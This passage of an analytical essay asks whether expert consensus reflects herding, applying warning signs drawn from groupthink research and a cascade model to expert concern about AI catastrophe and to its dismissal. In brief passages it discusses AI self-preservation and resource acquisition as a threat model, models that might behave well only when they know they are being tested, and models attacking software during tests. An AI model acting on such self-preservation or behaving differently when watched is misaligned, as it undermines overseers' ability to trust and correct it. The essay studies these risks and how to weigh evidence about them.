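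Another study reviewed by Esser links faulty methods to poor results more directly. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973 for seven faults in decision-making, such as failing to examine risks. Decisions with more faults tended to have worse outcomes for the United States and to increase international conflict. But the scores were based on published accounts by people who knew how the crises had turned out, and if Fischhoff is right, writers who know that a decision failed tend to notice and report more faults in it.

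Researchers have also looked mostly at disasters. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, summarises 17 case studies and states that all of them found evidence of groupthink. But his tables include a study that concluded groupthink was not to blame for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They also include a study that found signs of groupthink in American decisions that turned out well, during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91.

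Rose cites Robert Baron, who wrote in 2005 that groupthink occurs in far more settings than Janis had imagined. If its symptoms are a normal part of group life, finding them in a failed group shows very little, though supporters of the theory can take Baron's claim as a sign that the theory is important.

The symptoms are also hard to measure. One commercial questionnaire asks group members five questions about each of the eight symptoms. Esser reports that the consistency of the answers within each set ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. If group members cannot give consistent answers, a historian working from minutes will probably also struggle to identify the symptoms.

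The laboratory evidence is better for one cause of groupthink, a leader who pushes a preferred answer. In several experiments, groups with such leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. When a panel issues an official report, an outsider can often check for such a leader by finding out who chaired the panel and what that person had already said in public.

### When agreement pays

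People who endorse a popular claim often gain money and status, but how much evidence their endorsements then provide is less obvious. *Moral Inversion* (Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk, 2026) studies this question by adding such a reward to the cascade model. The paper is concerned with cases such as the Dreyfus affair, in which the French public blamed an innocent officer for another man's treason.

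People decide in turn which of two accounts to endorse. Each receives one point for endorsing the true account, plus a bonus v for endorsing the favoured one, whether or not it is true. A person therefore endorses the other account only if she thinks it has at least a (1 + v)/2 chance of being true. If the bonus is a quarter of a point, she needs to be at least 62.5% sure.

The bonus leads more people to endorse the favoured account. It also makes each of those endorsements weaker evidence, because some now come from people who privately lean the other way. In one example, the two accounts start out equally likely, and no private evidence is stronger than three to one. If the favoured account is false, raising the bonus from zero to a quarter increases the chance of a consensus on it from 25% to 50%. The chance that a consensus on the favoured account is correct falls from 75% to 64%.

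Gradwohl and colleagues prove that a larger bonus always has these effects if strong private evidence is rarer than weak evidence. Without that condition, the opposite can happen. In their second example, five people in seven have evidence that is 90% accurate, and the rest have evidence that is 75% accurate. Raising the bonus from 3/7 to 7/13 makes a false consensus on the favoured account less likely.

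With the smaller bonus, the first endorsement of the favoured account is worth odds of 6 to 1, enough to make everyone else follow. With the larger one, the first person might have endorsed the account despite moderate evidence against it. Her endorsement is therefore worth only 2.6 to 1, and the next person still considers her own evidence. This lowers the chance of a false consensus only slightly, from 16.3% to 15.6%. If the bonus rises to three quarters, a false consensus becomes more likely than it was at the start.

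In the model, everyone knows the size of the reward and allows for it correctly. In practice, outsiders rarely know how much a scientist gains by agreeing, so they may well give endorsements too much weight. But they should give more weight to people who speak against their own interests. In the second example, a larger bonus raises the value of the first endorsement of the unrewarded account from 6:1 to 9:1. By this reasoning, Richard Muller's confirmation of global warming deserved extra weight because of who had paid for it.

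### Which signs deserve the most weight

A lack of independent sources is the most useful warning sign. It scores best in the table, and the formula for correlated errors and Danchev and colleagues' study of drug claims support it better than the table's eight cases can. An outsider can also check for it without judging the science.

The next warning sign is reliance on a shared model, but only if the whole claim depends on that model. All the climate models that Roy Spencer examined overstate warming high above the tropics, but thermometer readings, which don't depend on the models, show that the Earth is warming. Economists had no comparable evidence that banks could survive a fall in house prices.

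The sign "confidence without new evidence" is probably less informative than its score suggests. Sunstein (2004), in *Group Judgments*, notes that discussion tends to make groups more confident and more united even when it does not make them more accurate. Experts in sound fields also hold discussions, so their confidence should rise too. Climate scientists and cancer researchers did not show this sign because new evidence kept arriving. "Misses not counted" may be a better sign than the first column of percentages implies, but most of its entries for the failed consensuses are disputed.

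Defenders of almost every consensus explain away some contrary evidence, because every large theory has some facts that do not fit. Whether anyone tested the explanation is a more useful sign. Cancer researchers later checked the odd finding about inhaling, whereas the CIA refused to obtain the rocket specifications that would have tested its theory about the tubes.

Rewards for endorsing a consensus are also common, and they are more a reason to discount individual opinions than to think the claim false. Dissenters complain most about penalties for dissent, but these deserve the least weight. Duesberg, who was wrong about HIV, met with rejection, as did LeCun, who was right about neural networks.

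## Apply the checks to experts' concern about AI risk

Nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, so a critic who suspects the experts of herding has to judge the warning signs without knowing who is right, though also without the bias of hindsight. The first check is still whether the experts agree, and on what.

### What AI researchers agree on

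An expert can think that AI risk deserves priority without thinking that catastrophe is likely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. Surveys and open letters often don't distinguish between these two views.

The most quoted figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

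In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use. Asked to weigh AI's benefits against its risks, 87% thought the benefits were at least as large as the risks.

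The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their answers depended heavily on the pace of AI progress the institute told them to assume.

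| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | Chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Greatest single worry about AI | 3.4% said existential risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Its standing panel of experts | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

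These results conflict less than the headlines about them do. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) misstates the London result in its title, because the survey asked for each person's greatest worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about job losses, which she thinks are almost certain. Another 4% named the difficulty of keeping AI under human control, which the London team counted separately.

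Campaigners for tighter control exaggerate in the other direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. Its evidence includes a 2023 statement signed by hundreds of prominent people, quotations from company leaders, and the 2023 survey, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This is good evidence that many experts take the danger seriously. But the other 62% gave a lower chance, and a signed statement does not show how many people declined to sign.

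In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies issued another statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day and included senior executives. The signatories warned of a "real risk" that AI will outrun people's ability to control it, but gave no probability of catastrophe.

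Support for slowing AI development may also be growing among researchers in general. In the London survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% favoured it (Tech Brew, 2025). Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a newer survey wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. But researchers may want to slow down because they worry about fraud or unemployment, so neither result shows that most of them expect catastrophe.

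Well-known experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's estimate is 20% and Geoffrey Hinton's is 10 to 20%. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton were allies over neural networks, yet Hinton's lowest figure is more than a thousand times LeCun's. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of catastrophe, but experts who simply followed one another would not be so far apart.

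AI researchers therefore broadly accept that the risk is worth taking seriously, but they have no consensus that catastrophe is likely. AI safety researchers, whose job is to prevent catastrophe, often give much higher estimates of its probability, and critics who allege herding mostly direct the charge at them.

### Who answers the surveys

Each survey team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan's team objects that the 2023 survey came from AI Impacts, an organisation concerned with existential risk, and pushed researchers to put a number on the chance of extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation described a survey on "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 15% of those contacted took part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions.

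AI Impacts puts the response rate of the London survey at 4%, while the London team reports 7.6%. Both numbers are right because they use different counts. Of the 99,516 people the team invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey, and the team analyzed responses from 4,260 (4%).

With response rates this low, a modest difference in how likely each group is to reply could change the result. Suppose half of those who answered in 2023 saw a risk of 5% or more, and such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then only a third of all researchers would hold that view, and the true median would be below 5%.

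AI Impacts has a good answer to this. It looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about extinction, and their median was also 5%. But the same result makes the figure less informative, because someone who has thought little about a question has little evidence to offer on it. She may choose 5% because it sounds like a small number or because she has heard it before.

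A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who came to a discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate before it began was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The question wording and date also differed, but nobody at the event had yet had a chance to persuade them.

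The same thing could happen when people choose careers. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 AI researchers are very worried about catastrophe. If 20% of the worried go into safety work but only 1% of the others do, the safety field will have 200 worried researchers and 90 others. About 69% of safety researchers will be very worried, compared with 10% of the whole profession, even if nobody influenced anybody. Agreement among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence both that they are right and that they copied one another.

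### The seven signs in two groups

The signs have to be read separately for AI researchers in general and for safety researchers.

| Sign | AI researchers in general | Safety researchers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few independent sources | Unknown | Present | Dated records of what experts had read before they became concerned |
| Confidence without new evidence | Absent | Unknown | Private estimates from the same people, repeated every few months |
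| Contrary evidence explained away | Unknown | Unknown | Statements, made in advance, of which results would lower an expert's estimate |
| Dissent penalised | Absent | Unknown | Hiring and grant decisions for equally qualified sceptics and believers |
| A shared model | Absent | Present | Separate estimates for each way in which a catastrophe might happen |
| Misses not counted | Absent | Unknown | A complete list of the early authors' dated predictions, scored by outsiders |
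| Endorsement rewarded | Absent | Present | Each donor's share of safety funding, and how much of it sceptics receive |

### Deference to Yudkowsky

The best evidence of deference comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a safety researcher. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he recalls that in 2016 he explained his choice of research topic with a chain of technical reasons. He now wishes he had answered, "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and then mentioned that the topic seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics. He thinks people who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He calls this a "correlated failure, caused by deference".

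He also thinks the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most things people can) will arrive soon is "less of a consensus than it seems". In his view, many people hold it because others do. He suggests that they say so openly, so that a critic can argue with the two or three people whose reasons everyone else relies on.

Wei Dai, who had taken part in the same debates for years, replied that several of Yudkowsky's mistakes were obvious at the time. Dai had argued in writing against some of them, including the idea that a small team could win a race to build safe AI. He thought anyone planning a career in the field could have studied the main questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a whole career.

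This is a stronger admission than most in the earlier cases, because it came before any verdict that could have given people a reason to shift the blame. But it concerns strategy and timing, and neither man had come to doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. The exchange therefore shows that safety researchers took their plans from Yudkowsky, but not how many also took their fear of a catastrophe from him.

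Hinton and Bengio are the most important possible exceptions. They were famous for their work on neural networks long before they warned of extinction, and they did not owe their careers to Yudkowsky's circle, so reputational herding is an unlikely explanation for their views. They still may not have reached those views independently, since either could have found the older arguments convincing or been swayed by the other.

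Researchers could trace some of this borrowing now. Experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the first three surveys of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Someone could count how many of those explanations use the same few arguments, much as Greenberg counted citations about muscle disease.

Another group of researchers tried to limit conformity while collecting opinions. In late 2025, they asked experts to rate AI risks anonymously over three rounds and showed them their colleagues' reasoning between rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity removes the embarrassment of disagreeing in public, but people can still assume that their colleagues know better. Without a second group that never saw the reasoning, nobody can tell how much of any change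 in the ratings came from good arguments.

### What tests of AI systems add

Experiments on real AI systems could make the case for concern independent of the people who first argued for it. If a model attacked someone's software during a test, for example, researchers could record what it did even if they had never read Yudkowsky.

They could then rerun the scenario, tell the model that its target was a real person, and see whether it attacked less often. If it still attacked, that would be stronger evidence of harmful behaviour than an attack on a target it thought was part of the exercise.

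Some tests measure ability instead. The computer scientist Dawn Song, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, cites two, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in real software.

Such results support only part of the argument for catastrophe. For AI to kill most of humanity, it would have to become far more capable, act against people's interests on a huge scale, and defeat every attempt to stop it. Song's examples are good evidence of growing capability, but they provide little evidence about how a model will behave outside a test or whether people could regain control. Iraq analysts showed how easily confidence in one step of an argument can spread to the next.

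The 2026 panel's forecasts give an idea of how much the evidence on capability should matter. If someone accepts the median estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and considers the two scenarios equally likely, her overall estimate is 6%. If she becomes certain that progress will be rapid, it rises to 10%. That is a large increase, but it still leaves a 90% chance that no such catastrophe happens.

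### The argument that safety researchers share

Many safety researchers rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it reach the goal. If so, a system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a harmful aim.

Intelligibberish reports that only 21% of the experts in one survey had heard of the term, and that those most familiar with safety theory were also the most worried. Perhaps the theory is right and persuades people who study it, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study it. Newcomers may also absorb the theory along with the field's other assumptions. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but it suggests that most AI researchers who see some risk of extinction did not get their estimate from this theory.

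Researchers also disagree about whether AGI is coming. In the London survey, 51% agreed that it was inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI association, in which 76% doubted that larger versions of existing systems would produce AGI. Economists before 2008 did not disagree this much about leaving banks out of their models.

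Some dangers do not depend on instrumental convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%. The causes forecasters mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But an event on that scale is far from extinction, and predictions of greater harm depend more on the shared theory.

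### Confidence and awkward evidence

According to AI Impacts, researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in its 2023 survey as in 2016, although AI had improved greatly in between. If researchers in general had been talking one another into alarm, that estimate should have risen.

Experts have since slightly raised their expectations of how much AI will change the world, for good or ill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers that 264 experts and skilled amateur forecasters gave in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all 264, 15% raised their rating by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. A small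 rise was reasonable because AI systems improved during those months. Respondents were evidently willing to change their ratings in either direction.

Safety researchers are harder to judge, because many of them went public at the same moment. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Others soon backed him:

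- Evan Hubinger, who helps lead safety research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models low, according to Common Dreams.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called a chance of at least 10% "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
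- Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports.

A run of endorsements after one person speaks could be an information cascade, or it could come from people who already agreed and are no longer afraid to say so. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind that June, said it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to prevent such an outcome, so he did not get the idea from Coxon. Only a record of the others' private estimates from before 8 September could show whether they had changed their minds. Either way, four people from the same few companies who read one another's posts are not four independent sources.

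Critics can also accuse safety researchers of explaining away good news. Suppose that newer models misbehaved less often in tests, but also said more often that they were being tested. An optimist would conclude that the models were safer, while a pessimist would suspect that they behaved well only when observed. The CIA reasoned similarly when it attributed fruitless searches in Iraq to good hiding places. Researchers could check the pessimist's suspicion by varying how realistic a test looks and seeing whether the models' behaviour changes. If it didn't, and safety researchers still kept their risk estimates the same, the accusation would be fair.

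### Dissenters, jobs and money

In AI research as a whole, people can have a career without saying they fear extinction. LeCun, who does not express this fear, is one of the most honoured scientists in the field, and most respondents to the London survey named other worries. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

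The evidence on how the safety community treats dissent is thin and mixed. Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts during their exchange about deference, accusing him of careless reading, and later withdrew the accusation. Other readers had upvoted Dai's criticism, and one openly defended him. The quarrel was over what the post meant, so it is weak evidence of how the community would treat someone who denied the risk.

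A critic who writes as titotal had more success in challenging how the Forecasting Research Institute reported one result. The institute had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported as if it were the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after the criticism, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The mistake matters for judging herding because experts answering such a question are predicting their colleagues' opinions. The 2026 question about mass deaths does not have this fault.

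Safety researchers also have an interest in the risk, because their jobs would disappear if everyone decided it was negligible. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports on critics who connect the 2023 survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has made AI one of its main concerns. AI Impacts replies that it has no need to please donors, because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of the budget went on paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each to reduce bias. This is a fair defence against the charge of slanting the results, but it does not address the broader worry that donors who fear AI decide which questions researchers get paid to study.

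Employees of AI companies have incentives both to play down the risk and to play it up. Their pay depends on continued progress, so a call to slow down goes against their interests and, by the reasoning of Gradwohl and colleagues, deserves extra weight. But warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt" and said that executives sound more moderate in the press than in private. If he is right, concern for reputation makes public statements calmer than people's real opinions. At the IMF before 2008, by contrast, confidential discussions were as optimistic as the published reports. Coxon is only one witness, though, and his announcement drew 24 million views.

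### Predictions that could fail

The early authors' record is mixed at best. Dai says Yudkowsky overestimated how quickly researchers would solve the theoretical problems he worked on, some of which remain open about 16 years later. But that misjudgment about research does not test the prediction that superhuman AI would be deadly. A few remembered errors are also weak evidence unless the successes are counted too, as lists of failed predictions about population have shown.

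The panel's forecasts are easier to check. In spring 2026 it predicted results on a test by the research group METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how many hours they would take a human expert. The best result at the time, at 80% reliability, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Some panel members may have seen this before they answered, since the survey stayed open until 11 May. The institute also scores forecasts strictly. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, the institute did not count this as the release restriction that the panel had forecast, because both models were already out.

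A forecast of extinction cannot be scored in this way. Hubinger's 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year. Even if that is exactly right, the world has a 97% chance of surviving the next three years, so its survival would be hardly any evidence against his forecast. The panel's forecast of a smaller disaster can be checked sooner. Its median figures imply roughly a 16% chance that by 2031 an AI event will kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, and a 31% chance by 2035.

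## Apply the checks to the dismissal of AI risk

Anyone who suspects AI safety researchers of following one another should ask the same about the people who dismiss their warnings. Dismissal has combined three claims:

1. AI will improve slowly.
2. AI will not become very capable.
3. Very capable AI will not cause a catastrophe.

Whether powerful AI would be dangerous matters only if AI becomes powerful. In that case, how worried people should be depends on the answer.

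### What AI researchers concluded in 2009 and 2016

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked leading AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. They talked for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One group suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". But the panel wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems.

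About five years later the panel's other chairman, Bart Selman of Cornell University, wrote in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the panellists saw no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and researchers felt they were "too alarmist".

The panel led to a longer project at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (Horvitz, 2014). In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a panel of 17 found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They expected no machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future and wrote that superhuman robots were not on the horizon "or probably even possible". In an article reposted by gotcha!, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads an institute concerned with existential risk, called that last claim controversial. Stuart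 Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wondered whether the panel was too optimistic but agreed that no threat was imminent.

These statements had official standing, but they do not establish a consensus on all three claims. Both panels were small, and their organisers chose the members. The median AI researcher gave an extremely bad outcome the same probability in a 2016 survey as in 2023. Most researchers probably agreed that the danger was distant, but nothing shows that most thought it negligible.

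### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants refined their forecasts and reasons in teams, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting one another's answers.

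| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| The same, among those who answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

In the later survey, when both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without that assumption. So they disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do. The comparison is rough, because only about 20 AI experts answered and the last question covered extinction from any cause.

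Superforecasters gave low estimates but still thought the subject mattered. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no result would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

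In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

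Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. These sceptics therefore also expected AI to become powerful, but they thought people would stay in charge much longer. The median sceptic thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned expert said 2045.

Neither project used a random sample. The concerned group in 2023 was recruited through recommendations from the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have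 been more worried than their colleagues.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. Readers noted that members of the public gave estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, but the effect on them is unknown.

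### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
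| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the last column gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That figure assumes the four results were independent, but they all depended on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

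Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts across all 38 questions, so they were not simply bad at forecasting technology. Both groups expected too much progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The typical member of either group was no more accurate than a forecast that nothing would change.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the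 end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof.

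Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favors his view, though he also lists his own misses. Other scorers found more mixed results. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking. The difference is partly due to timing, since several of the misses Todd lists came in 2026.

On at least one question, superforecasters were less cautious than experts or the public. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they expected AI to beat top human forecasters by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Even 2028 may be too late, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models already match superforecasters.

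### Which claims the record counts against

These misses are direct evidence against the claim that AI will improve slowly, at least for the years for which anyone has scored forecasts. Progress could still stall in the 2030s.

They also weaken the claim that AI will not become very capable. A system that solves a problem nearly three decades before the median researcher's forecast is more capable than most of the field expected. Mathematics has unusually clear answers, though, so someone could accept this result and still doubt that AI will soon run a laboratory or an army.

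The record doesn't show whether very capable AI would cause a catastrophe. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. A superforecaster could also admit to having misjudged the pace of AI progress without becoming very worried. By the group's own estimates, the chance of extinction by 2100 would rise only from about 0.2% to 1% if AGI were certain to arrive by 2070.

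### Signs of herding among those who dismissed the risk

The 2009 and 2016 panels were not independent. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Five of them also sat on the 17-member Stanford panel, including Peter Stone, who chaired it. Four others were on the seven-member committee that set the Stanford panel's task. An outsider who counted the two reports as separate endorsements would have counted some people twice.

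It is also unclear how closely the panellists had examined the arguments. The 2009 panel reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. Its chairmen wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they felt, but their interim report does not explain it. The Stanford panel's summary gives a reason for thinking that danger was not close, namely that each AI system took years of specialised work and could do only one kind of task. That describes the AI of 2016 but does not show that superhuman machines are impossible.

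The panel's members shared this picture of AI as a collection of specialised tools. They were still optimistic about progress in general, and thought self-driving cars would soon be common and traffic jams would be obsolete by 2030. But their picture of AI gave them little reason to expect a single system that could write software, answer exam questions and solve mathematical problems.

The panel's wording was also more confident than its predecessor's. The 2009 group was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, while the 2016 group doubted that superhuman robots were possible at all. Between 2009 and 2016, neural networks had made AI much better at recognising images and speech. However, "superhuman robots" may have meant only the machines in films, so the wording is weak evidence of growing confidence.

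Researchers had reasons to reassure the public. The Stanford panel warned that fear and suspicion could lead to "missteps that slow AI's development". Microsoft, the robot maker Rethink Robotics and X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, employed one panel member each, and the academics also stood to gain if the public trusted their field. Safety researchers had an equally plain interest, but neither group's interest shows that its members said things they did not believe.

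There is less evidence that people were penalized for raising the subject before 2023, when hundreds of prominent figures signed a statement about extinction. A young researcher who knew that senior colleagues found the warnings alarmist had a reason to choose another topic. But Russell, already a leading figure, announced a research centre on keeping AI compatible with human interests the same week he commented on the Stanford report. Records of rejected grants and job applications would show whether less famous people fared worse.

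The 2009 panel made no dated predictions that anyone could score, but the Stanford panel did. Its oversight committee hoped that later panels would learn from the Stanford panel's failures as well as its successes.

Superforecasters have allowed the institute to publish their misses, which few of the groups in the earlier cases did, but they may still have herded. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. That could mean they had better judgment, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. In the 2023 project, both sides also said they would learn a great deal from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible if their peers are well informed, but cascades also form when people change their minds because their peers did.

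### The case that dismissal was a fair response to the evidence

AI researchers in 2009 could see for themselves that progress had been slow. Horvitz and Selman wrote that their colleagues openly called it "somewhat disappointing" after decades of high hopes. Selman recalled that for more than 50 years machines could hardly see or hear. A researcher who remembered the failed promises of perceptrons and expert systems could doubt a new prediction without copying anyone.

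Once machines began to recognise images and speech, "a good fraction" of AI researchers changed their minds about the risk within five years, according to Selman. This also favours the same explanation. It does not rule out copying, since new evidence can break a cascade too, but it counts against punishment or conformity, because communities held together by those are much slower to change. However, slow progress only justified saying that the danger was far off, and gave the 2009 panel little reason to say that a loss of control would be unlikely once powerful AI arrived.

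Bold predictions about AI have continued to fail. The AI Forecast Ledger's unsigned *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one about a gold-medal result in mathematics. The failures include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the least careful, so its results do not contradict Todd. But they explain why a sensible person might discount what prominent people say about AI.

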